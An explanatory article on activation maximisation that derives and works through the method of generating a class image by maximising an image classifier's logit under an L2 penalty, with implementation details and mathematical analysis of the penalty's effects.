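# Generating a representative image for a classifier's output class by maximising its logit under an L2 penalty

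## The question, and what a classifier computes

Activation maximisation is a way to study a trained neural network by holding its weights fixed and searching for an input that makes one chosen unit respond strongly. In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes such as "goose" or "lemon", that unit can be the output for a single class, and the resulting picture is called the class image. The researcher wants to know which picture the network scores highly as, say, "goose". In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made class images for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by maximising a class's score minus a penalty on squared pixel values.

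Error rates alone do not show which parts of a photograph a classifier depends on. The network of Simonyan and colleagues ranked the correct class first on about 60% of the validation photographs, but a network could separate geese from other birds by the neck, or by the grass and water that tend to surround geese. Reading the weights does not help either, because there are too many of them. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the method to four networks ranging from about 4.2 million to 86 million parameters. The resulting pictures were easier to interpret. For the ladybird class, all four networks yielded red-and-black spotted patterns, but the smallest, MobileNet, tended to yield several ladybirds in one picture, which Zhu and Cangelosi take as a sign that it relies on local features. Like most interpretations of class images,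 this one is based on looking at the pictures.

Neuroscientists had used a similar approach on brains. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. The images that make a cell fire strongly are called its "preferred stimuli". Unlike the cat's brain, an artificial network is a known mathematical function, so the experimenter can use calculus to find the direction in which to change the image.

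### Images, weights and logits

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels has three integers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Written out in order, these 1,440,000 numbers form a single vector. The Stanford CS231n lecture slides *Image Classification* (2025) illustrate this with a greyscale image of four pixels, whose vector is (56, 231, 24, 2).

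Before training, practitioners commonly average all the training images pixel by pixel and subtract this mean image from every input. Suppose the mean image for the four-pixel example were (100, 120, 110, 90). The centred image, written x, would then be (−44, 111, −86, −88). So x = 0 represents the mean image, not a black picture, and viewing x as a picture requires adding the mean image back.

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then sums the products and a constant. The slides use raw pixel values and give the cat class the weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0) and the constant 1.1, so the cat score of the four-pixel image is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8.

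A convolutional network chains many such weighted sums. Its convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. The network also applies non-linear steps between these layers. Rectification (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. The network of Simonyan and colleagues has five convolutional layers, then a layer of 4,096 units each connected to everything in the layer before, then a last layer of 1,000 outputs, one for each class in its training set of 1.2 million images. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a function from x to 1,000 numbers.

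Those 1,000 numbers are the logits. The logit of class c, written S_c, can be any real number, including a negative one. To turn logits into probabilities the classifier applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where k runs over all the classes.

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example with three classes. The logits for cat, chicken and dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.09. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

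The softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities stay at 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The chicken's logit exceeds the cat's by 1.2, which makes chicken e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. (With two classes, this difference is the logarithm of the odds, which is where the word "logit" comes from.) A class's probability can therefore rise while its own logit stays the same, if the logits of the other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the probability.

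### What "unnormalised score" means

Their paper calls the logits "(unnormalised) class scores" and does not use the word "logit". The two are the same quantity because the softmax formula beside the phrase exponentiates the class score S_c. Dive into Deep Learning uses "unnormalized scores" in the same way.

"Unnormalised" can describe either S_c or exp(S_c), because the softmax exponentiates the scores first and normalises them only when it divides. The slides of Stanford CS231n label a raw score of 3.2 an unnormalised log-probability and its exponential, 24.5, an unnormalised probability. *Decouple then Converge* (2024), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, defines its "unnormalized score" as a product of powers of probabilities and takes the logarithm only afterwards, so that score corresponds to exp(S_c) rather than S_c.

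Maximising exp(S_c) instead of the logit S_c becomes a different method once a penalty is added. Without a penalty, both reach their maximum at the same image, because the exponential function always increases. The gradient of exp(S_c) equals exp(S_c) times the gradient of S_c, so it is about 9 times as large at a logit of 2.2 and about 22,000 times as large at a logit of 10. A penalty strong enough to limit the logit would therefore have little effect if the exponential were maximised instead.

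### The gradient with respect to the pixels

The input gradient of a logit S_c is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the entries of x. Each entry is the rate at which S_c changes as one pixel value changes. For the linear cat score, the input gradient is the list of weights, (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0), so raising the fourth pixel by 1 raises the score by 2.0, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 0.5. Centring doesn't affect the gradient, because rewriting the score in terms of x changes only the constant.

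In a deep network, the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels depends on the image. Suppose a toy network has two pixels, one rectified unit h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and a logit S = 3h. At x = (1, 1), the difference 2x₁ − x₂ is 1, so h equals this difference at and near that point, and the gradient of S is 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3). At x = (0, 1), the difference is −1, so h is zero and stays zero under small changes to either pixel, and the gradient is (0, 0).

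Backpropagation carries out the same calculation in a network of any size. It starts at the logit and works back towards the pixels, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule. Simonyan and colleagues write out the rule for each kind of layer. A convolutional layer convolves the gradient from the layer above with the flipped filter. A rectification step passes the gradient on where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Max-pooling sends the gradient only to the position that held the largest value. A single backward pass gives the logit's derivative with respect to every pixel. Activation maximisation uses these derivatives to change the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses backpropagation to change the weights.

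### From hidden units to class outputs

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced and named the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They studied deep belief networks and stacked denoising auto-encoders, which learn the structure of images without labels. They trained some networks on 2.5 million handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and others on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. For hidden units in the second and third layers, they maximised each unit's total input plus its bias, before the non-linear step. A logit is the same sort of quantity in the last layer.

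Erhan and colleagues searched only among images of a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), whereas the 2013 method limits the size of the image with a penalty. Without some such limit the problem may have no solution, because the input to a first-layer unit is linear in the pixels and scaling up the image can always increase it. With the norm fixed, the best image for that unit is proportional to its filter. For deeper units, Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, took steps along the gradient and rescaled the image to the dataset's average norm after each step. They tried nine random starts per unit and found, to their surprise, that most of them led to roughly the same pattern. This was not guaranteed, because the response of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the image and could have many separate peaks.

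A hidden unit of an unsupervised network has no label, however, so anyone who wants the network's picture of a face must first find out which unit, if any, responds to faces. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a nine-layer auto-encoder with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. To find a face unit, they assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces, and measured how well each unit separated faces from the rest, using the best of 20 thresholds for each. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". They then searched, again under a fixed norm, for the input that maximised that unit's activation, and the result looked like a face.

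In supervised training, every training image comes with its class label. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the last layer of a network trained this way has one output per class, so the experimenter knows in advance which unit represents "goose" and does not have to search for it. They believed they were the first to apply the method of Erhan and colleagues to ImageNet classifiers of this kind.

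### Saliency maps and searches through a dataset

The 2013 paper also introduces the saliency map, which uses the same input gradient but leaves a given photograph unchanged. The experimenter computes the gradient of S_c at that photograph, takes its absolute values and keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Bright spots in the resulting map mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. A saliency map takes one backward pass, while a class image takes many, with the picture updated after each.

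The map is useful for locating an object in a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues used it to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on class labels. A class image is not computed from a photograph, so it cannot locate an object in one. The map varies between photographs only because a deep network has non-linear steps. The linear cat score has the same gradient everywhere, so every photograph would get the same map, (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 2.0).

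Instead of optimising an image, one could search a dataset for the photographs with the highest goose logits. Erhan and colleagues noted that it is unclear how many of the top photographs to keep and how to work out what they have in common. Nguyen and colleagues add that the most informative image may not be in the dataset, and that a photograph can contain several possible causes of a response. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that photograph whether the bird or the branch produced the response. Optimisation can help because each change to the pixels follows the unit's gradient, so there is no reason for a branch to appear if it doesn't affect the score. But if branches do raise the score, because the training photographs of birds were full of them, a branch may well appear in the class image too, and it would then show something about what the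 network responds to.

The dataset search has the advantage of returning real photographs. Le and colleagues used both approaches on their face unit because the top images can reflect noise and an optimiser can get stuck at a local optimum. They set the 48 test images with the strongest responses beside the optimised picture. Optimised pictures can also look like fine-grained noise to a human. Nguyen and colleagues show one that the network classified as "bell pepper", which they obtained from a random starting image with no constraint on the pixels.

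## How the image is generated, step by step

Simonyan and colleagues look for the centred image x that makes

S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

as large as possible. Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values in x, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. For the four-pixel image with x = (−44, 111, −86, −88), the squares add up to 29,397, so with λ = 0.001 the penalty is about 29.4. The mean image, x = 0, has no penalty. The four-pixel image therefore beats it only if its logit is more than 29.4 higher.

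To raise this objective, the experimenter needs its gradient. Each value x_i adds λx_i² to the penalty, and the derivative of that term is 2λx_i. The gradient of the whole objective is therefore ∇S_c(x) − 2λx, where ∇S_c(x) is the input gradient of the logit. Gradient ascent moves x a short way along this vector. With step size η, the update is

x := x + η(∇S_c(x) − 2λx),

and collecting the terms in x gives

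x := (1 − 2ηλ)x + η∇S_c(x).

The factor 1 − 2ηλ is normally a little below 1, so each update shrinks the image slightly towards zero (the mean image) and then adds a small multiple of the logit's gradient. With λ = 0.001 and η = 1, the factor is 0.998, and a pixel value 50 above the mean drops to 49.9 before the gradient is added. A pixel that has no influence on the logit loses half its distance from the mean in about 350 updates, so only pixels that the gradient keeps pushing away from the mean stay far from it.

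Some later work applies the fade directly and leaves out the penalty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes L2 decay as replacing x with (1 − θ)x, for a small θ. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune multiplied the centred image by 1 − γ at every step, with γ = 0.01 in one set of pictures. This matches the penalty only when γ = 2ηλ, so the match depends on the step size η. In the penalised version, lowering η weakens the fade in proportion and leaves the best image unchanged. If γ is fixed, lowering η shrinks only the gradient's contribution, so the implied λ, γ/(2η), goes up. This happened when Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune lowered the learning rate and kept the decay. They had also made a blurring step more aggressive, and many classes never reached 99% confidence.

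### The algorithm

With the update rule in place, the whole procedure is short.

1. Load the trained network and hold its weights fixed.
2. Choose a class c, such as "goose".
3. Set every value of x to zero, so that the search starts at the mean image.
4. Run x forward through the network and read the logit S_c.
5. Backpropagate from S_c to the pixels to get ∇S_c(x).
6. Replace x with (1 − 2ηλ)x + η∇S_c(x).
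7. Return to step 4 with the new x, and stop after a set number of updates or when the objective no longer rises.
8. Add the mean image to x, bring the values into the range 0 to 255, and display the result.

In step 5, the backward pass starts with a 1 at the output for class c and a 0 at every other output, so the logits of the other classes don't affect the update. UBC course slides, which reuse material from Stanford, present the loop in four steps and mention that the search can also start from an existing image.

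Each update takes one forward and one backward pass, so 200 updates for each of 1,000 classes would take 200,000 of each. The searches for different classes are independent, so they can run in parallel. Simonyan and colleagues note that the final image is only a local optimum. Small changes no longer improve it, but a quite different image might have a higher objective.

### Three updates by hand

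For a two-pixel image with the linear logit S = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, each update multiplies the pixel values by the fade factor, 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9, and then adds 0.1 × (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4).

Each update multiplies the current values by 0.9 and then adds (0.3, 0.4). The first update starts from (0, 0) and gives (0.3, 0.4). The second shrinks this to (0.27, 0.36), and the addition brings it to (0.57, 0.76). The third shrinks that to (0.513, 0.684), and the addition brings it to (0.813, 1.084).

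| Updates | Image | Logit | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 0.125 | 2.375 |
| 2 | (0.57, 0.76) | 4.75 | 0.451 | 4.299 |
| 3 | (0.813, 1.084) | 6.775 | 0.918 | 5.857 |
| Limit | (3, 4) | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The image stops changing when the fade removes exactly what the gradient adds. The fade removes a tenth of x, so this happens when 0.1x = (0.3, 0.4), or x = (3, 4). After n updates the image has covered a fraction 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the distance to this point, which is 27% after three updates and 99% after 44.

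A small enough step size η affects how fast the image converges, but not its limit. With η = 1, the fade factor is zero and the image reaches (3, 4) in one update. With η = 2, the factor is −1 and the image alternates between (0, 0) and (6, 8) without converging. Larger steps make it diverge. If the fade γ is instead fixed at 0.1, the limit depends on η, and halving η from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the limit to (1.5, 2).

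In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image, so the experimenter has to recompute the gradient at every update and has no formula for the final image.

### The 2013 experiment

The 2013 network has five convolutional layers, with 64, 256, 256, 256 and 256 filters, followed by two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each and the output layer. Simonyan and colleagues based the design on the ImageNet network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, but narrowed it and set random parts of the training images to zero to vary them further. The network was a strong classifier for its time. On the validation set of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, its first choice was wrong for 39.7% of the photographs (the top-1 error), and its five best guesses missed the correct class for 17.7% (the top-5 error). Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported 40.7% and 18.2% for a single network.

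The paper shows class images for twelve of the 1,000 classes: dumbbell, cup, dalmatian, bell pepper, lemon, husky, washing machine, computer keyboard, kit fox, goose, limousine and ostrich. According to the caption, a single image captures different aspects of a class's appearance. None of the images could be mistaken for a photograph, but *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes them as having some recognisable features, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

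The paper leaves out most of the details needed to repeat the experiment: the value of λ, the step size, the number of updates and how the twelve classes were selected. It also gives no logits for the finished images, so we can't tell whether the network would have labelled its goose image "goose". Even if the goose logit was high, another bird's could have been higher. Simonyan and colleagues didn't measure recognisability either, for instance by asking people to name the class without seeing the caption, so their claim that the pictures are understandable rests on the reader's judgement of twelve examples.

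The 2014 replication by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune does not fill these gaps. They noticed that the earlier paper gave no confidence values and tried to produce comparable images, but they maximised the softmax probability instead of the logit and added a little random noise to the starting image. Their confidence figures therefore come from a somewhat different method.

*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective and reports its settings. Its method estimates how much each participant contributed to a jointly trained model, without access to their data. For each participant's network and each class, it maximises the logit minus λ‖x‖² and takes the final logit as evidence of how well the network has learned that class. The optimisation starts from random noise and runs for 200 updates, with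 a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.001.

Ukaye and colleagues' images are abstract, which they expected because they started from noise and used no constraint apart from L2. On FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the images for classes that a participant had in its data often had more contrast and clearer patterns, but did not look like clothes. These images are only loosely comparable with those from 2013, because the FashionMNIST network was small and had no convolutional layers. They still show that an optimiser can raise a logit usefully without producing a recognisable picture.

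In tests, step sizes between 0.01 and 0.1 with 100 to 400 updates worked well, while a step size of 0.001 or only 25 updates stopped the search too early. These settings were judged by the accuracy of the jointly trained model, so they may not be the best ones for producing recognisable pictures.

### Writing it today

A modern programmer can write the loop in a few lines, but several details can change the result without causing an error.

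The programmer has to put the network in evaluation mode separately, because holding the weights fixed does not do this. In training mode, dropout layers switch off random units, so the same image gets a different logit on each pass. Batch normalisation in training mode rescales a unit's values with the statistics of the current batch, so if a goose image and a lemon image share a batch, the goose image's logit depends partly on the lemon image. In evaluation mode, batch normalisation uses stored statistics instead.

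The programmer must also check which number the network returns. Many ready-made classifiers end with a softmax, so their output for "goose" is a probability. The 2013 method needs the value one step earlier, which the UBC slides label "Score for class C before softmax". (Simonyan and colleagues also tried the probability and found the pictures less visually prominent.)

#### Pixel scaling

Many current networks subtract one average per colour channel instead of a mean image, then divide by that channel's standard deviation. The common ImageNet standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue, when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

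If the programmer applies the L2 penalty to these scaled values, the penalty divides each squared change by the square of the channel's standard deviation, so a change in a green value adds about 4.5% more to the penalty than the same change in a red value. The overall scale matters much more. A standard deviation of 0.225 corresponds to about 57 on the 0 to 255 scale, and its square is about 3,300, so λ = 0.001 on scaled values is about as strong as λ = 0.0000003 on unscaled ones. Anyone who copies a published λ without converting it to their own program's pixel scale can make the penalty thousands of times too strong or too weak.

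#### Clipping

The penalty discourages large values in x but does not keep the image within the range that a screen can show. The mean image is added to x for display, so where the mean is 100, x must lie between −100 and 155 to keep the sum between 0 and 255. The programmer can clip x to these limits after every update, which restricts the search to displayable images, or clip it once at the end. Clipping only at the end may lower the logit, and running the clipped image through the network again gives its new value.

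#### Adam and weight decay

Ukaye and colleagues used the Adam optimiser rather than plain gradient ascent. Adam divides each value's step by a running average of the size of that value's gradient, so values with small gradients move about as fast as values with large ones. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) also uses Adam for activation maximisation, with a step size of 0.001 and 2,048 updates. Its step size is a tenth of that used by Ukaye and colleagues, but it makes about ten times as many updates, so the two searches can move each value by roughly the same total amount.

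Under Adam, the L2 penalty is no longer equivalent to the fade. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) makes this point about training network weights. When the penalty is part of the objective, Adam rescales its gradient along with the rest, so values with large gradients decay less than they otherwise would. AdamW, the variant of Adam that the paper proposes, uses decoupled weight decay, which applies the fade outside the rescaling.

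In the two-pixel example, Adam can produce different images depending on how the penalty is applied. With the penalty inside the objective, Adam's first update moves both pixels by 0.1, to (0.1, 0.1), because it divides each gradient by its own size. Adam takes a different path from plain gradient ascent, but it can still settle only at (3, 4), the one point where the gradient of the whole objective is zero. With decoupled decay, Adam receives only the constant gradient (3, 4) and adds 0.1 to each pixel at every step. If the fade factor is again 0.9, the image settles at (1, 1), where the logit is 7 and the objective is 6, compared with 25 and 12.5 at (3, 4). Because the two pixels are now equal, the image no longer shows that the second matters more than the first.

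Ukaye and colleagues included the L2 penalty in the gradient they passed to Adam, which is the right choice for the 2013 objective. With AdamW, the final image would no longer maximise the logit minus the L2 penalty. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that AdamW often works better than Adam for training, but that is no reason to prefer it here.

λ has less effect under Adam than under plain gradient ascent on how quickly a pixel with no influence on the logit fades towards zero. With the settings of Ukaye and colleagues, plain gradient ascent would multiply such a pixel by 0.99998 at each update, removing only 0.4% of its starting value in 200 updates. Adam rescales the penalty's tiny gradient to a full-sized step, so the pixel at first moves towards zero by about 0.01 per update. If the starting noise had given the pixel a value of 1, most of that noise could disappear within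 the 200 updates.

### The defaults of a library

Software packages provide defaults for many of these choices. By default, tf_keras_vis, a visualisation library for Keras networks, runs 200 updates at a step size of 1.0 with RMSprop, another optimiser that rescales gradients. It starts from uniform random noise, shifts and rotates the image slightly before each update, and runs the network in evaluation mode.

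These defaults differ from the 2013 method. The default constraints are a total variation penalty, which discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, and an L1 penalty on the absolute size of pixel values. The library also keeps a final softmax unless the user removes it, which the documentation recommends doing. According to the documentation, the defaults suit one network, VGG16, and users of other networks must tune them.

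If the library's norm penalty is switched from L1 to L2, it is still proportional to ‖x‖ rather than ‖x‖², because the tf_keras_vis code takes the square root of the sum of squares and divides it by the square root of the number of values. A squared penalty pulls the image towards zero more strongly as the image grows, but an unsquared one always pulls with the same strength. In the two-pixel example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5. Instead of reaching (3, 4), the image would grow forever if the unsquared penalty's pull were weaker than 5, and would be held at (0, 0) if it were stronger.

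A user who wants the 2013 objective therefore has to write a small penalty class that sums the squares, pass in an image of zeros as the starting point, and switch off the default penalties and the random shifts and rotations. By default, the library also clips the returned copy to between 0 and 255, but not the image being optimised. For a network that takes centred images, this would set every value below the mean to zero, so the user should turn the clipping off and apply it only after adding the mean image back.

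The squared penalty is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) describes a procedure for visualising features inside a network that subtracts a squared L2 term and a total variation term from the activation, and applies random transformations to the image at each step.

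## What the L2 penalty does and does not do

Without a penalty, a linear logit has no maximum, because scaling up the pixel values can always increase it. Simonyan and colleagues write such a logit as S = w·x + b, with weights w and a constant b. With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the image (3, 4) has a logit of 25 and the image (300, 400) has a logit of 2,500.

With the penalty, a best image exists, and a short derivation finds it. Completing the square gives

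w·x + b − λ‖x‖² = b + ‖w‖²/(4λ) − λ‖x − w/(2λ)‖².

Only the last term depends on x. It is never positive, and it equals zero only at x = w/(2λ), so this is the best image. For w = (3, 4) and b = 0, three values of λ give:

| λ | Best image | Logit | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (6, 8) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | (3, 4) | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

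Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 halves the contrast of the image, meaning how far its pixel values are from the mean image, but the ratio between the two pixels stays at 3 to 4. The penalty therefore doesn't affect the pattern in the image when the logit is linear.

Any positive λ also guarantees that a best image exists for a deep network built from weighted sums, rectification and pooling. Such a network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so the length of the logit's gradient with respect to the input never exceeds some constant L. The logit can therefore rise by at most L‖x‖ above its value at the mean image, while the penalty grows with the square of ‖x‖. Every image with a norm above L/λ has a lower objective than the mean image, so the best image must have a norm of at most L/λ.

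### The finished image and its gradient

A deep network has no formula like w/(2λ), but its finished image still satisfies an equation. The gradient of the objective, ∇S_c(x) − 2λx, is zero at any stationary image (one where the search comes to rest) if the logit is differentiable there. Rearranging gives

x = ∇S_c(x)/(2λ).

The centred image is therefore proportional to its own input gradient. The experimenter can check whether the search has finished by running one more backward pass and comparing the gradient with the image. If the two have different patterns, the search probably stopped too early, or clipping moved the image away from the optimum. A saliency map of a finished class image is also redundant, since it would show the absolute values of the same image, multiplied by 2λ.

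Rectification and max-pooling create boundaries where the logit's gradient jumps, and a local optimum can lie on one. At such an optimum, 2λx equals a weighted average of the logit's gradients in the adjoining regions.

The equation also implies that a pixel value stays exactly at the mean only if its gradient is zero, and in practice few gradients are. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports, from experiments with L2 decay and three other constraints, that even when part of an image already shows the main object, the remaining pixels generally have non-zero gradients. These pixels therefore also shift, forming a pattern that raises the activation a little.

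### What λ changes in a deep network

In a deep ReLU network without biases (constants added to the weighted sums), λ sets only the contrast of the best image, as it does in the linear case. Multiplying the image by a positive number a multiplies every weighted sum by a. ReLU preserves this factor, because max(0, ah) = a·max(0, h), and so does max-pooling. The logit is therefore also multiplied by a, so S_c(ax) = aS_c(x).

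For the proof, we write the image as x = ru, where r is its norm and u is a pattern of norm 1. The objective becomes rS_c(u) − λr². For a pattern with a positive logit, the best norm is r = S_c(u)/(2λ), which gives an objective of S_c(u)²/(4λ). The best pattern is therefore the one with the highest logit, whatever the value of λ. If no pattern has a positive logit, the best image is the mean image.

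The same holds for local optima, because substituting x = y/λ turns the objective into (S_c(y) − ‖y‖²)/λ. Every local optimum for one λ is therefore a rescaled copy of a local optimum for any other. The same conclusion follows from a general rule used in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), that if multiplying the input by a multiplies a function by aᵏ, it multiplies the derivative by aᵏ⁻¹. Here k = 1, so the gradient depends on the pattern but not on the contrast.

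*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that the output of a ReLU network without biases equals ∇S_c(x)·x. At a stationary image this gradient is 2λx, so the logit is 2λ‖x‖², twice the penalty, as in the table above.

#### How biases break the rule

Real networks have biases. In them, a change in λ can change what the image shows. Consider a two-pixel logit with one threshold:

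S = 2·max(0, x₁) + 4·max(0, x₂ − 5).

With λ = 0.5, the best image is (2, 0). The second unit responds only when x₂ is above 5, and at this λ the penalty on any such x₂ outweighs the gain. With λ = 0.1, the best image is (10, 20), so the weaker penalty adds a feature missing from the first image. Gradient ascent from (0, 0) would not find this image, because the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero there. The search would end at (10, 0), with an objective of 10 instead of 30.

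Subtracting twice the penalty from the logit of a finished class image gives the biases' contribution to that logit. The result is zero in a network without biases. In the example, it is −20 at (10, 20), which is the negative of the weight (4) times the threshold (5). *Full-Gradient Representation* counts both the explicit biases listed among the network's weights and "implicit biases", which cover any part of the output that the input gradient does not explain. It finds that the implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

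A very large λ keeps the image close to the mean image, where the logit is nearly linear if its gradient doesn't jump there. The class image is then a faint copy of ∇S_c(0), which a single backward pass could have produced. A very small λ allows pixel values so large that the biases hardly matter, and the best pattern approaches that of the same network without biases. No formula gives the right λ between these extremes, and experimenters choose it by looking at the pictures. Yosinski and colleagues varied the L2 decay from none to strong and found that strong decay made the optimisation fail.

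### The penalty and a limit on the norm

Erhan and colleagues had fixed the norm of the image instead of penalising it. The two approaches are closely related, because every image that is best under a penalty is also best under some limit on the norm. Suppose x* is the best image under the penalty and has norm r. If another image with norm r or less had a higher logit, its penalty would be no larger, so x* would not be the best.

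The converse holds if the logit is a concave function of the image, but the logit of a deep network generally isn't. In the two-pixel example with a threshold, the best image under the penalty is (1/λ, 0) when λ is above 0.2 and (1/λ, 2/λ) when λ is below 0.2. As λ falls past 0.2, the best image jumps from (5, 0) to (5, 10), and its norm from 5 to about 11.2. Under a norm limit of 10, the best image is about (4.5, 8.9), which is not the best image under the penalty for any λ. At λ of about 0.22, it is a local optimum of the penalised objective, but (4.5, 0) scores higher.

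In a ReLU network without biases, maximising the logit under an L2 penalty is equivalent to maximising it at a fixed L2 norm, as long as some image has a positive logit. A norm of r corresponds to a penalty weight of λ = S_c(u)/(2r), where u is the unit-norm image with the highest logit S_c.

Whether the norm or λ is fixed affects comparisons between classes. A fixed norm gives every class image the same overall contrast. Under a fixed λ, the image norm in a network without biases is S_c(u)/(2λ), where u is the class's best pattern at unit norm, so classes whose logits respond more strongly to their best pattern get higher-contrast images. If the lemon image is fainter than the goose image, the scale of the two logits alone could explain the difference.

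### The penalty as a Gaussian prior

Nguyen and colleagues describe L2 decay as a simple Gaussian prior over images, centred on the mean image. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which images are plausible before considering the class. If each value x_i independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², the image's log probability density is −‖x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. This equals −λ‖x‖² plus a constant when σ² = 1/(2λ).

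So choosing λ also means assuming how far pixel values usually lie from the mean. With λ = 0.001 on the 0 to 255 scale, the variance is 500 and the standard deviation about 22. To match the standard deviation of ImageNet pixels, roughly 57, λ would need to be about 0.00015.

By Bayes' rule, the density of an image given class c is proportional to p_c(x), the probability that the network assigns to the class, times the prior density. Taking logarithms gives

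log p_c(x) − λ‖x‖² + constant.

Maximising this expression finds the most probable image given the class, if the prior is right and the network's probabilities are accurate. The expression uses the log-probability of the class, whereas the objective of Simonyan and colleagues uses the logit S_c, which leaves out the log of the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes. That sum changes with the image, so omitting it can change which image maximises the objective. Reading the L2 penalty as a Gaussian prior is therefore exact only for the log-probability. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly use the gradient of the log-probability in their update.

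Even with the log-probability as the target, the prior describes photographs poorly. An image drawn from it is the mean image plus independent random noise at every pixel, like the static on an untuned television. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but the prior does not favour images with this property.

### Why the penalty does not favour smooth images

The penalty sums the squared pixel values regardless of their positions. Shuffling all the pixels of a centred goose photograph would make the goose unrecognisable but leave the penalty unchanged.

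The same point holds for spatial frequencies. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image, to high frequencies, which change from one pixel to the next. Parseval's theorem states that, with the transform suitably scaled, the sum of squared pixel values equals the sum of the squared sizes of these waves:

λ Σ_i x_i² = λ Σ_f |X_f|²,

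where X_f is the coefficient of the wave at frequency f. A given amount of energy (the squared size of a wave) therefore costs the same at every frequency.

The L2 penalty does not favour low spatial frequencies over high ones. For example, the four-pixel row (10, 10, −10, −10) has a bright half and a dark half, with all its energy at the lowest frequency above zero. The row (10, −10, 10, −10) alternates at every pixel, with all its energy at the highest frequency. Both rows have a sum of squares of 400, so they have the same penalty.

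Natural images tend to have more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, a pattern Yosinski and colleagues refer to as a "1/f" spectrum. A Gaussian prior that matched this spectrum would penalise each wave in inverse proportion to its usual energy. If the usual energy fell with the square of the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency would be penalised a hundred times as much for the same energy. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) note in *Feature Visualization* that blurring the image at each step is equivalent to an L2 penalty scaled by frequency in this way.

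Parseval's theorem and the stationary-point equation together show where the noise in a class image comes from. The equation holds for each wave separately, so X_f = G_f/(2λ), where G_f is the gradient's coefficient at frequency f. The finished image therefore has the same mix of frequencies as its gradient. If the gradient is mostly high-frequency noise, so is the image, and a larger λ makes the whole image fainter, not just the noise.

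The penalty discourages extreme pixel values. Moving one pixel from 0 to 100 adds 10,000λ to the penalty, while moving 100 pixels from 0 to 1 adds only 100λ. If all the pixels affect a linear logit equally, both changes raise it by the same amount, so the penalised objective is higher when the change is spread over many pixels. Yosinski and colleagues say they use L2 decay because it tends to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. But the many pixels that change can be anywhere in the image, so the penalty doesn't make the picture coherent.

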